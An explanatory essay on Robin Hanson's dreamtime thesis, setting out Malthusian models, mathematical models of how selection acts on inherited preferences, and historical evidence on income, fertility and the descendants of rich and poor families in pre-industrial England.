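# Economic Growth as a Release from Selection on Values: The Dreamtime Thesis and the AI Economy

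## The dreamtime thesis and the ideas it rests on

The dreamtime thesis is an account of why people in rich societies can live by beliefs and values that do little for their survival or their number of descendants, and why this may not last. For about two centuries, output has grown faster than population. Incomes have risen far above what people need to stay alive and replace themselves, so people can spend money on their ideals, or act on mistaken beliefs, and still live well. The economist Robin Hanson named the period in his essay *This is the Dream Time* (2009). He took the word from Aboriginal Australian belief, in which the events of the dreamtime establish a society's values and laws. Hanson predicts that population will eventually catch up with output and that incomes will fall back towards the minimum. People who act on beliefs that hinder their survival or reproduction will then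 lose out to those who do not.

The economics behind this forecast goes back to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that the poor could never permanently escape poverty, because better times would bring more surviving children and so more people to feed.

### How a Malthusian economy works

In a Malthusian economy, population grows whenever income per person exceeds a certain level, so gains in output eventually lead to more people rather than higher incomes. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a draft chapter of his book *A Farewell to Alms*, derives this from three assumptions: birth rates rise with living standards, death rates fall with them, and living standards fall as population rises. The birth and death rates determine the one income at which births equal deaths, which Clark calls the subsistence income.

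Living standards fall as population grows because the supply of land is fixed. Clark gives the example of a farmer with fifty acres. Working alone, the farmer lets cattle or sheep fend for themselves. With a second worker he can keep milk cows, with several more he can plough for grain, and with many more he can hoe vegetables. Each extra worker increases total output by less than the one before, so output per person falls.

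Suppose someone invents a better plough. Income rises above subsistence, births outnumber deaths, and the population grows. As more people share the same land, income per head falls, and the population stops growing only when income is back at subsistence. In a numerical example from *Explaining the flat part of the hockey stick*, a section of CORE Econ's economics textbook, 1,500 farmers start at subsistence, with 500 kg of grain each. New technology raises that to 600 kg, and the population grows until 2,100 farmers are living on 500 kg each.

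How fast the gain disappears depends on how strongly people respond to it. Ashraf and Galor (2008), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, write output as Y = (AX)^α L^(1−α), where A is technology, X is land, L is the number of workers and α is the weight of land in production. Each person in their model has a single parent. An adult with income y spends a fixed share γ of it on children and pays ρ for each one who survives, and so raises γy/ρ children. Population is steady when that number is one, which happens when income equals ρ/γ. Since this income does not depend on A, technology changes the size of the population in the long run but not income per person.

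The model also gives the path back. If income is z times subsistence in one generation, it is z^(1−α) times subsistence in the next. Take α = 1/2 and let output double overnight:

| Generation | Income per head (subsistence = 1) | Population (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 3.36 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 3.67 |
| Long run | 1.00 | 4.00 |

More than half of the gain is gone after one generation, and nearly all of it after four. The population ends up four times as large because land has a weight of one half in production, so the population must quadruple to halve output per head.

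Real populations moved more slowly than this. In the first generation of the example each couple raises four surviving children, whereas Clark puts the average before 1800 at 2.005 per woman. English wages also adjusted slowly. In CORE Econ's series they rose from 61 per cent of their 1860 level in the 1280s to 96 per cent in the 1490s, after the Black Death of the fourteenth century had cut the population, and they did not return to their 1280s level until about 1600. So several generations in a row could live well above subsistence in a Malthusian economy. Economic historians also dispute how much of the past the model describes. Persson (2008), in *The Malthus delusion*, complains that Clark uses it as an all-purpose explanation and dismisses income estimates that do not agree with it.

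### Subsistence, selection and slack

Subsistence in this sense is the income at which a population stays stable, which can be well above what a person needs to survive. For example, a couple lives at subsistence if their earnings just cover raising the two children who will replace them. Clark estimates that an English farm labourer's daily wage bought about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and nine in 1650. The population was stable at both dates, so both wages were subsistence incomes, though two pounds a day would have kept the labourer himself alive and fit for work. The level depends on customs and disease, because anything that lowers births or raises deaths at a given income pushes it up. An unpleasant implication is that plague, filth and war made people richer. For a digital mind, which runs on computer hardware, subsistence is the cost of that hardware and the energy to run it.

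Low income matters to the thesis because it makes unusual priorities harder to sustain. Suppose a baker closes every Saturday because he believes that work on the Sabbath is wrong, while a rival on the same street opens all week. His belief is a costly value, meaning that acting on it makes his business grow more slowly than his rival's. Selection pressure is how strongly a difference like this affects the rate at which its holders multiply or gain resources, here how quickly the seven-day bakery outgrows the six-day one. If both bakeries barely cover their rent, the Sabbath-keeper may be out of business within a year, but if he owns his building outright, he can close on Saturdays for the rest of his life. The money he saves on rent is slack, meaning resources beyond what survival and competition demand.

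Scott Alexander argues in *Studies On Slack* (2020) that slack, a term he credits to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, can be useful because some improvements are possible only where competition is loose. He imagines animals that need three separate mutations to gain an eye. Each mutation makes an animal need one per cent more food, and none helps until all three are in place. Eyes never evolve under perfect competition, because the first animal with one mutation dies out, but they never spread if there is no competition. Tenure is one remedy for the same problem in universities, where Alexander thinks researchers who face review every year will turn out fashionable papers and neglect long projects that might have produced something valuable.

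Wealth can protect people who hold a value that selection disfavours, but it weakens selection against the value only if it also weakens the link between holding it and leaving fewer children, shops or copies. The word "relaxation" tends to obscure this distinction. Suppose that one family line in Ashraf and Galor's model spends a tenth less on children than its neighbours. At subsistence, it raises 0.9 children per adult to their one, and after seven generations it has shrunk to less than half its size. If technology instead keeps everyone's income at twice subsistence, the same line raises 1.8 children per adult to the neighbours' two. It grows fast, and nobody in it suffers for its values, but its share of the population falls just as quickly as at subsistence.

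### Hanson's essay

Hanson asks what people in the very distant future will think of people today. He expects these descendants to have spread through space, redesigned their minds and bodies, and split into many local cultures. They will already know most of what is worth knowing, so discovery will be rare. If they are free to reproduce, most will live near subsistence, because no economy can keep doubling for a million years with the atoms of one galaxy, and because some groups will always breed faster than the economy grows. He still thinks they will be basically happy.

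Hanson argues that these descendants will recognise themselves in ancient foragers, who also lived near subsistence in scattered groups, with slow growth and little contact with strangers. Foragers were ignorant and believed many false things, but these illusions rarely hurt them much because the resulting behaviour suited the world they lived in. For instance, a man who overrated his abilities might persuade others to have confidence in him too.

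The short era in between has fast growth, global culture and what Hanson calls consequential delusions, or "wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values that matter". He groups the two because both steer people away from the behaviour that would leave the most descendants. But someone with a non-adaptive value, such as preferring scholarship to a large family, has made no factual error, so a reader can accept Hanson's point about selection without agreeing that such values are delusions.

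He gives seven reasons why the present is so prone to them, and only two concern wealth itself. The first is that rich people have buffers, so they can act on a crazy belief and still live long and happily. The second is that humans seem to have evolved to put more effort into display when times are good, through leisure, medicine, charity, moralising and patriotism, because allies and a reputation last into bad years and few physical goods do. Compared with the ancestral world, times have been good throughout the modern era.

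The other five have to do with speed, scale and technology. Knowledge has grown so fast and overturned so much that many people think anything is possible, so no idea stands out as a delusion. People also signal to each other without knowing it. Hanson thinks they pay for doctors largely to show that they care, and take up politics to show their character and loyalty, while sincerely believing they are doing it for the patient or the nation. Such self-deception did little damage in the world where it evolved, but it does more in a world that keeps changing. A bigger world also requires more abstract thought, which Hanson thinks evolved to impress others, so people tolerate abstract ideas that look good but are false. Foragers enjoyed drugs, music and stories now and then around a campfire. These are now available all day as "super-stimuli", stronger than anything human tastes evolved to handle.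 Finally, people evolved to respond to eloquence, drama and repetition as well as to logic, and modern professional writers and storytellers are far better at using these to persuade than anyone in an ancestral tribe.

Ten years later, in *Dreamtime Social Games* (2019), Hanson reduced the explanation to "because we are rich". His book *The Age of Em* (2016) gives at least as much weight to the speed of change. It argues that farming changed people's surroundings faster than genes could adapt, and that industry changes them faster than even culture can. Wealth and rapid change are separate causes. A poor population in a fast-changing world would have no buffer against selection, but could still be badly adapted until selection caught up. If the world stopped changing, a rich population might keep its comforts and slowly lose whatever habits held its numbers down.

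Hanson's examples of non-adaptive behaviour in the essay are uneven. The strongest is the demographic transition, in which societies have far fewer children as they grow rich. This is non-adaptive by any biological definition. He also lists products bought for what their advertisements imply about the buyer, food with taste but no nutrition, medicine that adds nothing to health at the margin, and schooling that adds nothing to productivity. He adds extreme mating patterns, unusually fierce warriors, strange religious and political beliefs, and democracy, which he faults for heeding the passing thoughts of the median voter over the considered opinions of experts. These last examples are opinions about politics and manners more than findings about fitness, and he offers no evidence that democracies spread less well than their rivals. *The Age of Em* uses stricter definitions, under which behaviour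 is biologically maladaptive if it does not even roughly maximise a person's number of descendants, and a culture is maladaptive if it does less than it could to win adopters through war, trade, teaching and proselytising.

### The return of adaptation

Hanson argues that selection will eventually fit people's behavior to their environment again, and that slow, stable ages will follow. Before then, though, deluded people will be making decisions about nuclear weapons, bioterror, global warming or "rampaging robots", and a few of those decisions might permanently change the options open to everyone who comes later.

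Hanson allows one exception, strong central control of reproduction. A reader replied beneath the essay that this is hardly exotic, since whoever is in charge tends to restrict reproduction once it starts to cause trouble. Hanson answers the point in *The Age of Em*. Evolution needs only variation and differential selection, so stopping it would require controlling almost all reproduction everywhere by force. Partial control can backfire, because uneven limits favour those who are good at getting around them, and if political power brings the right to reproduce, selection will favour people good at getting and keeping power. He thinks coordination on the necessary scale is far beyond present abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the possibility more seriously in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where he describes a "singleton", a world order with only one independent agent at the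 highest level, and suggests that it could control even the direction of evolution.

Hanson neither praises the dreamtime nor simply disapproves of it. He pictures later ages telling tragedies about people who saw the adaptive era coming, were horrified, and tried in vain to prevent it. He also concedes that adaptive behaviour can be bad for life as a whole. In *The Age of Em* he mentions people who celebrate maladaptive behaviour as a revolt against the genes and hope that humanity will choose its own future. Others expect to lose to selection in the end but mean to act on their own preferences while they can. Both groups value slack because it leaves room for art, philosophy, friendship and love that bring no competitive return.

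Hanson has since criticized the essay. In *Dreamtime Drift* (2024) he wrote that the subject of delusions had distracted him. He had noticed that selection on cultures had weakened, but had not thought about what this would do within the dreamtime, or about how painful it might be to strengthen selection again. In October 2026 he was still looking for ways to make cultures adapt without "mass death and fragmentation".

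### Four separate claims

The thesis combines several claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

The dreamtime thesis assumes that poverty kept behaviour adaptive. The Malthusian model does not show this, because it explains only why income stayed near subsistence, and subsistence could be comfortable. Clark notes that England's birth rate was sometimes below 30 per thousand, while the highest recorded rates are 50 to 60. The customs that kept births this low appear to be maladaptive values that lasted for centuries in a Malthusian economy. Either they had some hidden advantage or selection against them was weaker than Hanson supposes.

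The thesis also claims that growth relaxed the pressure of selection. Rich societies do let people survive with habits that would once have ruined them, but as the example of the two family lines showed, surviving is different from keeping one's share of the population. Hanson reports that richer people used to have more children than poorer people and now have fewer. If so, selection may have changed direction without becoming weaker.

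The claim that the relaxation must end depends on limits to growth and on the timescale considered. According to Bostrom, average income can rise in the long run only while the economy grows faster than the population. When he wrote, the world economy had been growing by about 3 per cent a year and the population by just over 1 per cent. He thought that Malthus would eventually be proved right if present conditions were somehow frozen, because people inclined to large families would come to predominate. That could take a very long time. Hanson's argument from physics spans a million years and is compatible with a dreamtime that lasts for thousands of years more.

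AI could make the wait much shorter. Raising a human worker takes decades, but software can be copied as soon as someone pays for another machine to run it. Bostrom warned that if people could upload their minds to computers and copy them, a Malthusian situation could arise quickly unless something restricted the copying. Hanson guesses that the first machines able to replace human workers wholesale will be emulations, or "ems", digital minds made by scanning particular human brains, and that they will arrive within roughly a century. He expects competition among copies to push their wages down to about the cost of running them. In the same scenario, most humans live comfortably in retirement on their investments in the em economy, so the dreamtime could end for the ems but continue, at least for a time, for the people who own the capital.

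## Mathematical models of selection on preferences

How long a costly value can last depends on how much it slows its holders' growth and how long a generation takes. Suppose a population contains two types of people who differ in one inherited value. In each generation the type without the value multiplies by a factor G, and the type with it by the slightly smaller factor G(1 − s), where s measures the selection pressure against the value. The ratio of holders to non-holders therefore changes by G(1 − s)/G = 1 − s in one generation, and after t generations it is

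(1 − s)^t × the starting ratio.

If people who hold the value leave 1 per cent fewer descendants per generation than those who don't, the ratio of holders to non-holders halves when 0.99^t = ½, which takes about 69 generations. That is about 1,700 years at 25 years a generation, or about 16 months for something that reproduces once a week.

| Cost per generation (s) | Generations to halve the ratio | At 25 years each | At one week each |
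|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 17,300 years | 13 years |
| 1% | 69 | 1,700 years | 16 months |
| 10% | 6.6 | 165 years | 7 weeks |

Near-extinction takes much longer. A type with a 1 per cent reproductive disadvantage needs about 914 generations to shrink from 99 per cent of the population to 1 per cent, or nearly 23,000 years for humans.

The formula does not include poverty. Poverty may well make s larger, as it does for a baker who closes on Saturdays and can barely pay his rent, but a short generation time can produce the same change with a much smaller s. A comfortable population that copied itself every week could lose most holders of a slightly disadvantageous value before a starving human population had raised one generation of children.

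The growth factor G also cancels out, so the ratio falls equally fast whether G is 1 in a stagnant economy or 2 in a booming one. This is why the family line that spent a tenth less on its children lost ground as quickly at twice subsistence as at subsistence. Growth therefore relaxes selection on a value only if it reduces s.

### Selection through deaths and through births

Whether growth reduces s depends on how the value reduces its holders' number of descendants. A household near subsistence that gives a tenth of its grain to a temple may lose a child in a bad year. When grain is cheap, giving the same tenth has almost no effect on how many of its children survive. But if a household follows a religion in which one child in ten joins a celibate order, wealth does not reduce the loss of descendants. Growth can therefore remove most selection through mortality without weakening selection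 through fertility.

The geneticist James Crow devised an index that puts a ceiling on selection through deaths and through differences in fertility. The index is the variance in couples' numbers of offspring divided by the square of the average number. *Cancer incidence increasing globally* gives the mortality part as the number of people who die before reproductive age divided by the number who survive to it. If half of all children die young, this part equals 1. If one in a hundred does, it is about 0.01, so better food and medicine can shrink the scope for selection through deaths a hundredfold. But if every child survives, and half the couples have no children while the other half have four, the average is two and the variance is four. The index is then again 1, entirely because of differences in fertility.

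Real selection is weaker than this, because many differences in births and deaths are due to luck or circumstances. *Opportunity for natural selection among some selected population groups of Northeast India* notes that the index is only an upper limit, reached if all the differences were selective and children fully inherited them. The importance of deaths also depends on how many births they prevent. *Lifetime reproductive output* calculates that a rise in mortality reduces average lifetime offspring most among the Hutterites, a religious community with very large families, and least in developed countries today.

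When mortality falls, a motive that once increased reproductive success can also start to reduce it. If child survival mattered more than the number of births in the human past, and high-status parents lost fewer children, then parents who strove for status on their children's behalf would have left more descendants. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* reviews work by behavioural ecologists who suggest that this psychology helped to drive the modern fall in fertility. Parents in safe, rich societies still spend more on each child and have fewer of them, although nearly all their children would have survived without the extra spending.

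### Work, saving and the largest sustainable population

Economists have used this kind of reasoning to ask which preferences would eventually remain under selection. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled a steadily growing economy whose population adjusts to its resources. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximize biological fitness given the available resources, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain.

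A simple example shows why the two results go together. Suppose an island can support 1,000 hard-working, thrifty people, or 900 people who prefer more leisure. When 900 leisure-lovers live there, they just replace themselves. If a few thrifty families arrive, they more than replace themselves, and the population passes 900. The leisure-lovers now have less land each and fall below replacement. Growth stops at 1,000, when only the thrifty are left. The group that survives is the one that can still replace itself at the highest population density.

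The same competition determines how much people save. Let each worker have capital k and produce f(k) after wear and tear, and let the population grow at rate n. Equipping new workers takes nk per worker each year, which leaves f(k) − nk to consume. Consumption is greatest where f′(k) = n, when one more unit of capital yields just enough to keep up with population growth. Economists call this the golden rule of saving because it gives the highest consumption that every generation can share. Hansson and Stuart find that selected agents follow this rule, acting as if they were adding up the wellbeing of present and future generations without discounting the future. If the population is constant, they accumulate capital until an extra unit adds nothing to f(k).

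In Hansson and Stuart's model, poverty selects for people who save for their great-grandchildren as readily as for themselves. A taste for leisure can last only to the extent that rest helps a family maintain its numbers. The amount of work and saving that selection favours depends on the environment. Jason Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains that in the model a harsh climate raises the benefit of extra consumption and keeps the population sparse, which leads each person to supply more labour. The extra labour raises both the productivity and the amount of capital, so selection favours a taste for work and for accumulating capital. Hansson and Stuart suggest that this could be why regions with cold winters were the first to leave the Malthusian economy.

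Collins finds this hard to reconcile with the usual Malthusian picture, in which productive regions are densely populated. He thinks one might have to assume that the first settlers acquired these preferences when the land was nearly empty, and that their descendants kept them after it filled up. He also observes that Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires. Their low saving could be a fitness-reducing value that growth has allowed to spread, but it could equally mean that the model leaves something out, perhaps the choice between spending on oneself and spending on children. Collins, Baer and Weber, in *Evolutionary Biology in Economics* (2016), point out that Hansson and Stuart implicitly assume that consumption increases fitness and never say how people make this choice. This omission makes the model harder to apply to the dreamtime, when many people spend their money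 on things other than children.

### How heavily selection discounts the future

Hansson and Stuart's agents give their descendants full weight because the model treats children as genetic copies of their parents. Human children carry only half of each parent's genes. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers worked out how this affects patience.

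In his central case, a mother can use resources now to improve her own chances of survival, or invest them at an interest rate i for her daughter. The daughter receives the proceeds one generation (T years) later, when she is as old as her mother is now. By then each unit has grown to e^(iT). But a daughter shares half her mother's genes, so a gene for saving gains only half as much from helping her. If the population grows at a rate ρ, a later birth is also a smaller share of a larger population, which reduces its value by a factor of e^(−ρT). Rogers assumes that selection has finished its work, so that no mutation could do better by saving more or less. The two uses must then be equally good:

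½ × e^(−ρT) × e^(iT) = 1, which gives i = ln(2)/T + ρ.

Rogers takes T as 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, and ρ as roughly zero, as it was for most of human existence. This gives a discount rate of about 2.4 per cent a year, which he considers close to real long-term interest rates. If children were identical to their parents, the ½ would become 1, the ln(2) term would vanish, and the discount rate would equal population growth, as in Hansson and Stuart's model.

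Rogers also calculates discount rates for people who do not know which relative will receive a benefit. A 20-year-old woman should value a benefit due when she is 40 at 53 per cent of its face value, and should discount a five-year delay at about 6 per cent a year. Older people should be more patient. Rogers sees some support for this in the high crime rates of young adults, since crime often brings immediate rewards and later penalties, but that pattern has many other possible explanations.

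The figure of 2 per cent has not held up well. Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, a comment on Rogers's paper of the same title, note that mothers have children at different ages. If a mother gave birth at 20, her daughter will reach the mother's present age in 20 years, and Rogers's formula requires an interest rate of 3.5 per cent. If she gave birth at 30, the formula requires 2.3 per cent. No single market rate suits both cases, so for most such transfers the best choice is an extreme one, such as saving nothing. Robson and Szentes also object that Rogers values all daughters of the same age alike, although a daughter who inherits savings has better prospects than a sister who does not. In their example, his method produces too little saving, and the correct rate depends in a complicated way on how consumption affects survival at each age.

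The effect of relatedness survives this criticism, and Robson and Szentes's own equation still includes a factor of two for it. Other things equal, parents whose children are exact copies should be more patient than parents whose children are half-copies. In *Evolved Preferences*, a message to an email list, Hanson (1997) therefore expected the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction to win as people found ways other than sex to exchange information. He imagined a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians revise their beliefs by the rules of probability).

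### How selection could have helped to end Malthusian conditions

In *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth*, Galor and Moav (2002) criticize Hansson and Stuart's model because its economy never escapes Malthusian conditions, yet those conditions do not affect which type wins. Malthusian conditions only limit the total population, so the losing type disappears instead of becoming a smaller share of a growing population. In Galor and Moav's own model, which type wins depends on how rich people are.

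Their population consists of a "quality type", who care a great deal about their children's education, and a "quantity type", who care less about it. Each person has one parent and divides a fixed amount of time between work and raising children. The number of children a parent has equals the total time spent raising them divided by the time each child takes. Educating a child takes more of the parent's time but raises the child's later earnings. The table gives illustrative numbers.

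| | Quantity type | Quality type |
|---|---|---|
| Time each child takes | 20% | 22% |
| When poor: time left after earning subsistence | 20% | 24% |
| Children per parent | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| When rich: time parents choose to give to children | 26% | 26% |
| Children per parent | 1.30 | 1.18 |

Poor parents must first earn enough to eat, and they spend whatever time is left on raising children. Parents of the quality type are better educated, so they earn their food in less time. The time they gain more than makes up for the extra time each child's education takes, so they have more children as well as better-educated ones. Above a certain income, both types spend the same share of their time on children, however much they earn. Higher earnings then no longer lead to more children, but education still makes each child take more time, so the quality type have fewer children than the other type.

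In the example, selection runs at about 8 per cent a generation against the quantity type when people are poor, and about 9 per cent against the quality type when they are rich. The pressure changes direction but hardly changes in size, although Galor and Moav describe the change as a weakening of evolutionary pressure. Wealth lets individuals with a taste for education survive, but their lineages shrink relative to those of the quantity type.

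Before the reversal, selection helps bring about growth. As the quality type spreads, average education rises and technology improves faster. Faster change makes education more useful, and eventually even the quantity type choose to educate their children. Education and technology then reinforce each other, and the economy takes off. Galor and Moav think earlier bursts of invention faded because too few people valued education enough to sustain them. After the take-off, both types respond to rapid technical change by having fewer, better-educated children. In this model, the modern fall in family size is therefore mainly a response to new conditions, and selection works against the parents who reduce their family size most. In the long run, the quality type's share of the population falls towards zero, but growth continues, though more slowly, because the quantity type still educate their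 children.

Collins, Baer and Weber (2013) simulate the model in *Economic Growth and Evolution*, and Collins (2015) reports the simulations at length in his doctoral thesis. Starting from 1 per cent of the population, the quality type bring about a take-off after roughly 45 generations, or 900 years at 20 years per generation. Their share never reaches 5 per cent, so a small change in the mix of inherited preferences is enough to transform the economy.

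Collins then adds a third type that values education even less, also starting at 1 per cent of the population. Little changes for the first 60 generations. Once the economy is growing, this type has the most children, and its spread lowers average education until technical progress stops. Growth lasts only about 20 generations, or 400 years. Income then falls back to its original Malthusian level, with a larger population, and never recovers because the high-fertility majority absorbs every later gain.

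This comes close to Hanson's forecast, but Hanson's economy stops growing because it runs out of room, while Collins's loses the educated people on whom growth depended. Collins's result also relies on finely adjusted numbers. The quality type puts a weight of 1 on education and the quantity type 0.9, and the economy would never take off if the second weight were below 0.894. The model also omits any tendency for larger populations to produce more ideas, and including it might prevent the relapse. The model's population stops growing during the take-off, whereas the populations of real industrial countries grew fast until the end of the nineteenth century. Collins found no parameter settings that corrected this. Historical records are needed to establish whether richer and more educated families left more descendants before industrialisation.

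### Inheritance, environment and time

All these models need children to resemble their parents. In Galor and Moav's, preferences pass down a family line without any alteration. To see how much this matters, suppose that holders of a costly value multiply more slowly by a fraction s, but that in each generation a fraction u of the other type's children adopt the value, and nobody gives it up. If holders make up a share p of the population, the non-holders' share changes by a factor of (1 − u)/(1 − sp) per generation. It stops changing when

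p = u/s.

A value whose holders have 1 per cent fewer children can therefore persist in half the population indefinitely if half a per cent of other people's children adopt it in each generation. If more than 1 per cent adopt it, everyone ends up holding it. Celibacy has an s of 1, because celibate people have no children, yet a religious order that recruits 2 per cent of each generation will keep 2 per cent of the population. Galor and Moav concede that if people learned from and imitated the quality type, both types could coexist in the long run. When holders' children abandon a value, it disappears faster than the holders' birth rate alone would suggest.

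Genes transmit preferences more reliably than persuasion does, but they account for only part of the variation in economic preferences. Collins and colleagues report estimates that genetic differences explain 33 per cent of the variation in saving behaviour and 20 to 57 per cent of the variation in attitudes to risk. At 33 per cent, if people with above-average numbers of children saved three percentage points more than everyone else, genes would make their children save about one point more. The evidence on patience is weaker. Collins and colleagues describe a search across common genetic variants that found an effect on trust but no significant one on patience, though the method was imprecise. Rogers considers the objection that people learn patience from their culture, and the reply that selection shaped the capacity for culture, so people tend to learn what selection would have favoured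 anyway. He thinks neither is entirely correct. He says a model of natural selection is less accurate where culture matters, but the difference may be small. A small difference is more plausible for the distant past than for a period in which norms can change within one lifetime.

Calculations with a constant s also assume that the environment stays the same. Metz, Geritz and Nisbet (1992) list constant relative chances of survival among the assumptions of the simplest textbook model of selection. When conditions vary, the long-run result depends on the product of the growth factors from every generation, and a rare disaster can outweigh a long run of ordinary years. Suppose that hoarding food lowers a family's growth factor by 1 per cent each generation, but that once in fifty generations a famine halves the number of families without a hoard. Over fifty generations, the small losses reduce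 the hoarders' relative numbers to 0.61 times their starting level, and the famine doubles that to 1.21. An observer who watched for only ten generations between famines would wrongly conclude that hoarding was maladaptive.

Disasters also affect patience. In *Impatience and aggregate risk*, Collins gives the extreme example of a population that each year either doubles or dies out, so that its expected size never changes. If the population survives, it has doubled every year. Selection therefore favours discounting the future at a rate that matches this growth, and the survivors will be much less patient than if the same risk of death had struck individuals independently. One should expect golden-rule savers in a world without such shared catastrophes.

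Finally, selection needs enough generations to work. Galor and Moav argue that the 10,000 years between the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution were sufficient, and cite adults' ability to digest milk, which spread among peoples who kept dairy animals. That period is about 400 generations, long enough for a 1 per cent reproductive advantage per generation to multiply a type's relative numbers 56-fold. The two centuries of modern growth are only eight generations, in which a value that reduces its holders' reproduction by 1 per cent per generation loses less than a twelfth of its relative numbers, while one that reduces it by 10 per cent loses more than half. Most values that reduce reproduction only slightly would therefore still be common today even if growth had done nothing to protect them. A population that reproduced every week would go through eight generations in two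 months.

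## Evidence from economies before and during industrialisation

Hanson assumes that before about 1800 better technology made populations larger but not richer, and that life near subsistence kept people's habits close to those that left the most descendants. Economic historians have fairly good evidence about population and wages but much less about how adaptive people's behaviour was, and some of the evidence on behaviour counts against him.

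### Technology, population and income

Ashraf and Galor tested the Malthusian model by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. If the model is right, countries with better technology or better land should have had more people per square kilometre but no higher income per head. A dense population may itself produce more inventions, so they needed a measure of technology that did not depend on population. They chose the number of years since people in each country took up farming, because early farmers gained a lasting lead in writing, transport and other skills. As a further check, they predicted the start of farming from the number of domesticable wild plant and animal species in each region.

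Income estimates for 1500 exist for only 31 countries. In that group, Ashraf and Galor found the following:

| A 1 per cent increase in | Change in population density | Change in income per head |
|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began | +1.34% | +0.16% |
| Productivity of land | +0.58% | +0.04% |

Both effects on density are statistically significant, but neither effect on income is. The density results also hold in a larger group of 147 countries. Changes over time follow the same pattern. Advances in technology between 1000 BCE and 1 CE were associated with denser populations over the next thousand years, but had little effect on income.

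The evidence on income is the weaker half of the test. With only 31 countries, the test can't rule out that a country with twice as long a history of farming was about a third richer. The income figures also come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who had very little data for 1500 and almost none for the year 1. If he had filled the gaps by assuming stagnation, the test would have reproduced his assumption. Maddison denied doing so, and Ashraf and Galor report that their results hold up in checks for this problem.

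England has much better records, but they fit the model less well. Crafts and Mills (2009), in *From Malthus to Solow*, confirm that real wages had no lasting trend until the end of the eighteenth century. But they find no "positive check", Malthus's term for deaths rising as living standards fall. They also find that the "preventive check", by which people marry later and have fewer children in hard times, broke down in the mid-seventeenth century. English wages therefore stayed flat for more than a century without the responses that were supposed to hold them down. Other researchers think births kept responding. De la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2019), in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England*, cite Kelly and Ó Gráda, who counted births in 404 parishes and found fewer when economic conditions were bad.

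Wages may have stayed flat partly because productivity grew so little. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimate in *When Did Growth Begin?* that English productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600, and then grew by about 2 per cent a decade until 1800. Without productivity growth, wages can stay flat even if population responds weakly to income. They also conclude that population growth pushed wages down only slowly, which fits the long delay before English wages fell back after the Black Death.

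### Luxuries and selection between groups

In *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?*, the economist Lemin Wu argues that even a strictly Malthusian economy could have grown rich in some ways. He separates goods that help people survive and raise children from goods that only make life more pleasant. Suppose each family on an island needs ten sacks of grain a year to replace itself, and also weaves two bolts of fine cloth. A better plough only leads to more families with ten sacks each. But a better loom lets each family weave four bolts. Fine cloth does not keep children alive, so the population does not grow and the families keep the whole gain.

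The economist Brad DeLong expresses the same point as a formula in his lecture notes (DeLong, 2022). If people devote a share 1/φ of output to necessities and the population is stable, income per worker settles at φ times the cost of subsistence. A society that devotes half its output to luxuries therefore ends up with twice the income per worker of one that devotes everything to necessities.

Data from pre-industrial England provide some evidence of this effect. In *The Determinants of Income in a Malthusian Equilibrium*, Strulik and his co-authors assume that people buy more manufactured goods and have fewer children when those goods become cheaper. Their model predicts that improvements in farming leave long-run income unchanged but improvements in industry raise it, and the English data support both predictions.

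Wu asks why luxuries did not make the ancient world steadily richer. If the supply of luxuries per head had grown by just 0.1 per cent a year, people would have had twenty times as many after 3,000 years. The Malthusian mechanism would not prevent this growth, so Wu proposes another cause, selection between groups. A society that is good at producing food becomes crowded, while one that is good at producing luxuries stays comfortable and thinly populated. People tend to move from the crowded society to the comfortable one, bringing their food-producing skills and customs. Wu calculates that even a slight bias in migration can cancel a strong tendency for luxuries to grow. He uses the same theory to explain why some old market economies, such as Rome and Song China, became unusually prosperous.

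The puzzle may be smaller than Wu thinks. Historical measures of income capture luxuries poorly, so living standards could have improved in many ways that they miss. A wage expressed in pounds of wheat leaves out songs, festivals and carved doors. Ashraf and Galor's records of early industry distinguish only between societies with neither pottery nor metalwork, those with pottery, and those with both.

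On either view, a population at subsistence can still have slack. A farmer who spends idle winter weeks carving figures of saints may leave as many descendants as he would have otherwise, though he would probably leave fewer if he gave away his seed corn.

A custom that does use up food can also last if everyone follows it. Suppose a whole society burns a tenth of its harvest as an offering. In Ashraf and Galor's model, if land has a weight of one half in production, the population settles 19 per cent lower than it otherwise would. Each family then harvests more, and after the offering has as much grain left as a family in a society without the custom.

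Selection still works against the offering in two ways. A family that secretly keeps its tenth can raise more children than its neighbours, so the custom needs enforcement or a steady supply of converts. The society also has fewer soldiers and sends out fewer migrants than its rivals. But selection between societies is usually slow, because societies collapse or absorb one another far less often than families die out. A well-enforced custom could therefore last for centuries at subsistence, even though it kept the population well below its potential.

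### Who left more descendants

Selection within a society depends on who has surviving children. Clark and Hamilton (2006), in *Survival of the Richest*, studied English men's wills from 1585 to 1638 and found that the richest men left twice as many children as the poorest. Clark uses 2,731 wills to give a fuller account in *Malthus and Darwin*, another chapter of *A Farewell to Alms*. He calculates that a man had to leave 2.07 children, on average, for two to reach age 16. Men who bequeathed less than £25 typically left fewer than two, while those who bequeathed £1,000 or more left over four.

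The economy created few new positions for all these children of the rich, so many of them moved down socially. Merchants' sons became petty traders, and craftsmen's sons became labourers. Clark thinks they took habits such as prudence, hard work and patience with them, and that the spread of these habits helped cause the Industrial Revolution.

Clark tests whether poor men left some of their children out of their wills by comparing the numbers of sons and daughters named. Fathers were much more likely to omit daughters, so frequent omissions would produce a surplus of sons. The wills name 1.04 sons for every daughter, close to the 1.03 he would expect if fathers had named every child.

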